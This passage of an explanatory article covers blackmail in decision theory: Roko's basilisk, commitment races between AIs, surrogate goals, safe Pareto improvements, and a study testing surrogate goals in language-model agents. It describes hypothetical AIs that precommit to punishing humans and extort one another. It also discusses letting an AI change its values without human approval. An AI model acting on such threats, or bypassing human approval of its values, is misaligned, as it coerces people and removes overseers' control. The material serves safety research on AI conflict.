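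Randomizing can also make refusing blackmail much less risky. The victim of mechanical blackmail could pay with a probability just under 1000/1001, and the blackmailer would still lose money on average by starting the program. If she started it by mistake, he would lose about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 he would lose by always refusing. For this to work, she must be able to predict his odds but not the outcome of his random draw, or she would blackmail him only when he was going to pay. He must also know what she stands to gain and lose. Against Alice and her button, Bob could pay at most a third of the time. If a victim knows nothing about the blackmailer, the only safe probability of paying is zero.

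### Roko's basilisk

The basilisk combines blackmail with "acausal trade", in which two agents who cannot communicate each do something the other wants, because each can work out that the other will do the same. The simplest example is cooperating with an exact copy of oneself. LessWrong's article on the basilisk explains how blackmail might work in the same way. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows from his source code that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, his threat can influence her even though he doesn't exist yet.

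In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to AI. His argument had four steps:

1. People may one day build a very powerful AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection, a goal that Yudkowsky had called "coherent extrapolated volition".
2. Such an AI would want people to have built it as early as possible.
3. It might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reduce them.
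4. It would especially target people who had thought about this argument, because they would be better able to work out what it would do.

If the argument were sound, reading it would put a person in danger, which is why people named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, and he was not trying to frighten people into donating. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for several years. He later said he feared that some variant of the idea might be harmful and saw no benefit in spreading it. The ban drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that LessWrong's users believed it, although most of them had rejected it.

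Yudkowsky replied in 2010 that there is an "obvious equilibrium" in which people take part in all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. The test for threats supports treating the two differently, because an AI that knew nobody would respond to the prospect of punishment would have no reason to punish anyone. But Yudkowsky had no proof that such an equilibrium exists, and according to LessWrong's article, nobody has yet formally defined one.

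The replies to Roko contain three defenses, which rest on different assumptions. The simplest is that the AI would have no motive to carry out the punishment. By the time it existed, people would already have donated or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. This is decisive if the AI follows CDT. But the same reasoning implies that the hitchhiker will not pay the driver once he reaches the city. As Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014, most theories that reject this reasoning in cases of cooperation also cast doubt on it as a defense against the basilisk.

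Another defense is that people know too little about the AI for it to gain anything by punishing them. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. Punishing them helps the AI only if they can tell whether it really would, and donate only if so. The hitchhiker's driver could detect lies, but nobody can examine the mind of an AI that does not yet exist. Someone who donates out of fear after reading a forum post would donate even if the AI were bluffing, so the AI gains nothing by following through. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. People also have no way to know which of many possible AIs to obey, and one AI might punish them for helping another.

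The remaining defense is to commit never to respond. LessWrong's article recommends this against blackmail in general, since a victim who will certainly refuse is not worth threatening. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the weaker predictor has an advantage here. If an AI can predict a human perfectly but the human can't predict the AI, the AI will see any commitment the human makes, but the human can't see the AI's commitments.

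But a blackmailer might commit to carrying out its threats even if its victims have committed to refuse. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, even when both sides can read each other's source code, the blackmailer committing and the victim giving in is just as plausible as the victim holding firm. A larger threatened harm also makes refusing harder to justify. If someone values avoiding the punishment a million times as much as the donation, then by the earlier calculation, refusing is the better policy only if the AI errs in fewer than about one in a million cases.

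Humans also probably cannot bind themselves so firmly, given how many of the Filipino savers defaulted. Ignoring the basilisk is easier in one respect, because it requires no action and nobody arrives to demand payment. Fear can still weaken a resolution, and Roko reported that the idea had given one person terrible nightmares. An AI that could predict people accurately would also know who had only said they would refuse.

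If commitment fails, people are still protected by how little they know about a future AI, even if the AI doesn't follow CDT and they are frightened enough to give in. A person who would donate under a credible threat is still safe as long as their donating doesn't depend on what the AI would actually do. Yudkowsky warned that someone might find a way around this protection, but nobody has shown how a human could learn enough about a future AI to do so. Two AI systems that could read each other's code would lack this protection and would have to rely on their commitments.

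## When commitments clash: commitment races, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A commitment protects an agent poorly if the other side has made one too. If Ann and Bob both throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents could end up in this position because they understand how useful commitments are. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

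### Why agents race to commit

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent treats a penalty that somebody set up to extort money from it like any other bad outcome. He calls these agents "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior, since even a coward will resist a threat if giving in would invite more of them. But if the stakes in one encounter are high enough, reputation may not matter much. Whoever commits first can then dictate terms, because the other agent will treat the commitment as a fact and make the best of it.

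Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other side when it commits, not on clock time. If Bob commits on Monday and Ann commits on Friday without having heard about it, Bob gains nothing from being four days ahead, because his commitment didn't influence hers. An agent can even lose its advantage by thinking, if it works out what its opponent has committed to and then adapts. This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much about each other. One way to do so is to become updateless as soon as possible, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each of them gains by committing early.

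The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example of clashing commitments. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either has finished checking, in which case their successors demand 120% of the resource between them.

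This can happen even if neither AI is stupid. Suppose that a conflict leaves both with nothing, and that each AI must demand either 60% or 40%. Demanding 40% always succeeds, while demanding 60% succeeds unless the other AI also demands 60%, so 60% is the better bet whenever the chance of that is below one in three. If each AI puts the chance at one in four, it expects to get 45% on average by demanding 60%, so both will demand 60% and get nothing. Each AI could promise to back down if their demands clash, but an opponent who knew about the promise would demand more, so each has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

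Agents may also clash while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each committed to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. The first objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained. Suppose they are dividing $100 and the first AI has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI $33.33 and the second $66.67, because the second could have gained twice as much. If each AI demands what its own standard allows, they ask for $116.67 in total, and each considers the other a bully.

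Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not be true of AIs, because an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves for life. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he now says he is glad he couldn't actually commit to anything. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

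### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under his rule, an agent accepts unfair demands only some of the time, so the other side gains nothing by demanding more, however early it commits. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build will be like that, especially early on. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

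DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that replies like Yudkowsky's assume the opponent chooses its demand in response to your policy of resisting unfair demands. The policy can't deter an opponent that committed earlier, when it expected to meet someone more compliant. In the 60% example, each AI's commitment was a reasonable bet given what it believed, even though it lost the bet and may then carry out a threat that helps nobody.

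The target won't let its policy depend on what threateners demand, because that would make it exploitable. A threatener can reason the same way and refuse to let its demand depend on what targets will accept. DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness doesn't resolve this conflict. Two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demand are still playing Chicken, and they may start from different priors about who will swerve. Very capable agents also may not all settle on the same way of bargaining, because the best method depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and different AIs may have met different opponents.

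DiGiovanni nevertheless expects that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since fair demands are acceptable to more opponents and so carry less risk. Yudkowsky's rule also limits the damage when only one side has made a mistake, but it can't help if both sides have already bound themselves to take more than half.

Filip Sondej proposed a way to catch such clashes before they do harm. Under his "Boomerang" protocol, agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and no commitment becomes binding until a fixed time has passed. Suppose the delay is one minute, and Alice commits to driving straight one second before Bob does. Both can see who was first, and only Bob may make his final decision depend on hers, so he can decide to withdraw unless Alice withdraws. The agents submit their final decisions in encrypted form and reveal them after the deadline,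 so nobody gains by announcing a decision early. But agents can still make commitments outside the system, and Sondej thinks the hardest part would be getting a system that everyone relies on to adopt the rules.

Another attempt is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents have plenty of time to think, because the only important deadline is when they look at what the other side has committed to. Until then, each can work out a moderate demand and a mild penalty that applies if the two demands add up to more than is available. In the post's example, two agents that each commit to taking 51% of a pie end up with 47% each, so a small misjudgment leaves them only slightly worse off.

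Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any opponent who committed without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception cannot have encouraged those opponents to commit. But if agents reason like this, an opponent who commits blindly to a large demand will win, and the commitment race starts again. The author still thinks the method might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster, provided the two sides' demands are roughly compatible.

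### Surrogate goals

If agents can't always prevent clashes, they can try to make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats away from what an agent's principal (the person or group it acts for) values. Thwarting the added goal doesn't harm the principal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named it and compared the added goal to a "honeypot".

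Suppose Alice demands $50 from an AI agent that manages Bob's money. If the agent refuses, she will spend $100 on advertisements that do $200 of damage to Bob's business. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it doesn't. Bob now tells the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her running the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead:

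| Alice's threat | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Run advertisements** | 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $100 = $5 | 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $200 = $95 |
| **Burn $100** | 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $100 = $5 | 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $0 = $35 |

Alice does just as well as before, and Bob saves $60 on average. He still loses $35, because a surrogate goal doesn't stop Alice from extorting money. A commitment never to pay would save him the whole $95 if she believed it and left him alone, but it would cost him $200 if she had committed to running the advertisements regardless. The surrogate goal's advantage is that it works even when neither side backs down.

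For this to work, Bob's agent must be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one. If it gave in to money-burning only 60% of the time, Alice would lose $10 on average by threatening it, and she would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in 80% of the time, she would gain $20 on average, which would give her more reason to make threats. The goal must also be credible. Bob would like his agent to refuse, because he isn't harmed when Alice burns her money, so Alice has to be convinced that it won't refuse more often than before.

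Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both are worth $5 to her. To give her one, Bob could have the agent yield slightly less often to the original threat. But if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to real threats without any benefit. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that each side may not know how attractive the two kinds of threat are. Bob can match them in this example only because he knows what the advertisements would cost Alice.

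### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario to see how often it gave in, and checked whether it treated the surrogate threat as it had originally treated the ordinary one.

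They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three-step prompting** used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation.
- **Three-step prompting with a fine-tuned translator** used a model with extra training for the translation step.

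Three-step prompting uses separate conversations because a model might be less likely to give in to a threat if the conversation reveals that the threat is harmless. The conversation in which the model makes the decision contains only the ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior most closely, with three-step prompting a close second, and both did much better than the simple prompt. Three-step prompting had the fewest side effects. In a further 1,216 scenarios, the models could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat, so ideally the new goal would not affect their behavior. Three-step prompting changed it by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus considerably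 worse on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current systems. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the default instructions, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target's side. The threats were fixed text, so the results don't show whether a real threatener would believe that the target had the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

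### Would agents choose a safe improvement?

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who act through representatives. These people can agree to change their representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies, without having to predict how the representatives will play.

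Another SPI replaces a war with a lottery. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a war over territory worth $100 million, and fighting would cost each of them $30 million. War is worth $20 million to each on average. If they instead toss a coin for the territory whenever negotiations fail, the average rises to $50 million each. They can make the same demands as before, without agreeing on a fair division.

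An agent may still have reasons to decline a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Its opponent might bargain harder once conflict becomes less costly. The two sides might also insist on different SPIs, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would accept anyway. In its model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting.

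In their example, two AI assistants must schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and if the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite slot, there is no meeting. An assistant that can renegotiate first works out whether this will happen. If so, and if the other assistant is also willing, both switch to the third slot.

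Each principal then gets 1, the same as if they had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players never do worse in expectation by being willing to fall back this far. The fallback gives the opponent no more than it could have had by giving in, so offering it doesn't reward the opponent for being stubborn. Players can offer a range of such fallbacks and take one that both accept, which partly solves the problem of choosing between SPIs.

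The assumptions are strong. The players commit independently of each other, can read each other's code exactly, and are certain that no opponent will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the independence assumption may not be essential, but sees possible trouble with the one about punishment, since an opponent might look only at whether an agent uses SPIs and bargain harder against those that do. The Center also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

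Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Some SPIs improve only on a particular default, and an agent might have an option better than both the default and the SPI. Bob prefers losing $35 to losing $95, but that doesn't show he should choose the surrogate goal over a commitment never to pay. The 2024 paper tries to close the gap with SPIs that improve on any strategies the agents might have started with. In a discussion quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld stresses that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. If an agent sets its demands knowing that a failed negotiation will no longer hurt it, it has a reason to ask for too much.

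The order matters because an early commitment could rule out SPIs later. The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort, but its 2026 agenda is about how they or their developers might prevent this by mistake. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that are incompatible with SPIs, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to build such tests. Even a sensible safety rule, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could cause the problem. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting the AI adopt one without approval if it cannot possibly consult a human.
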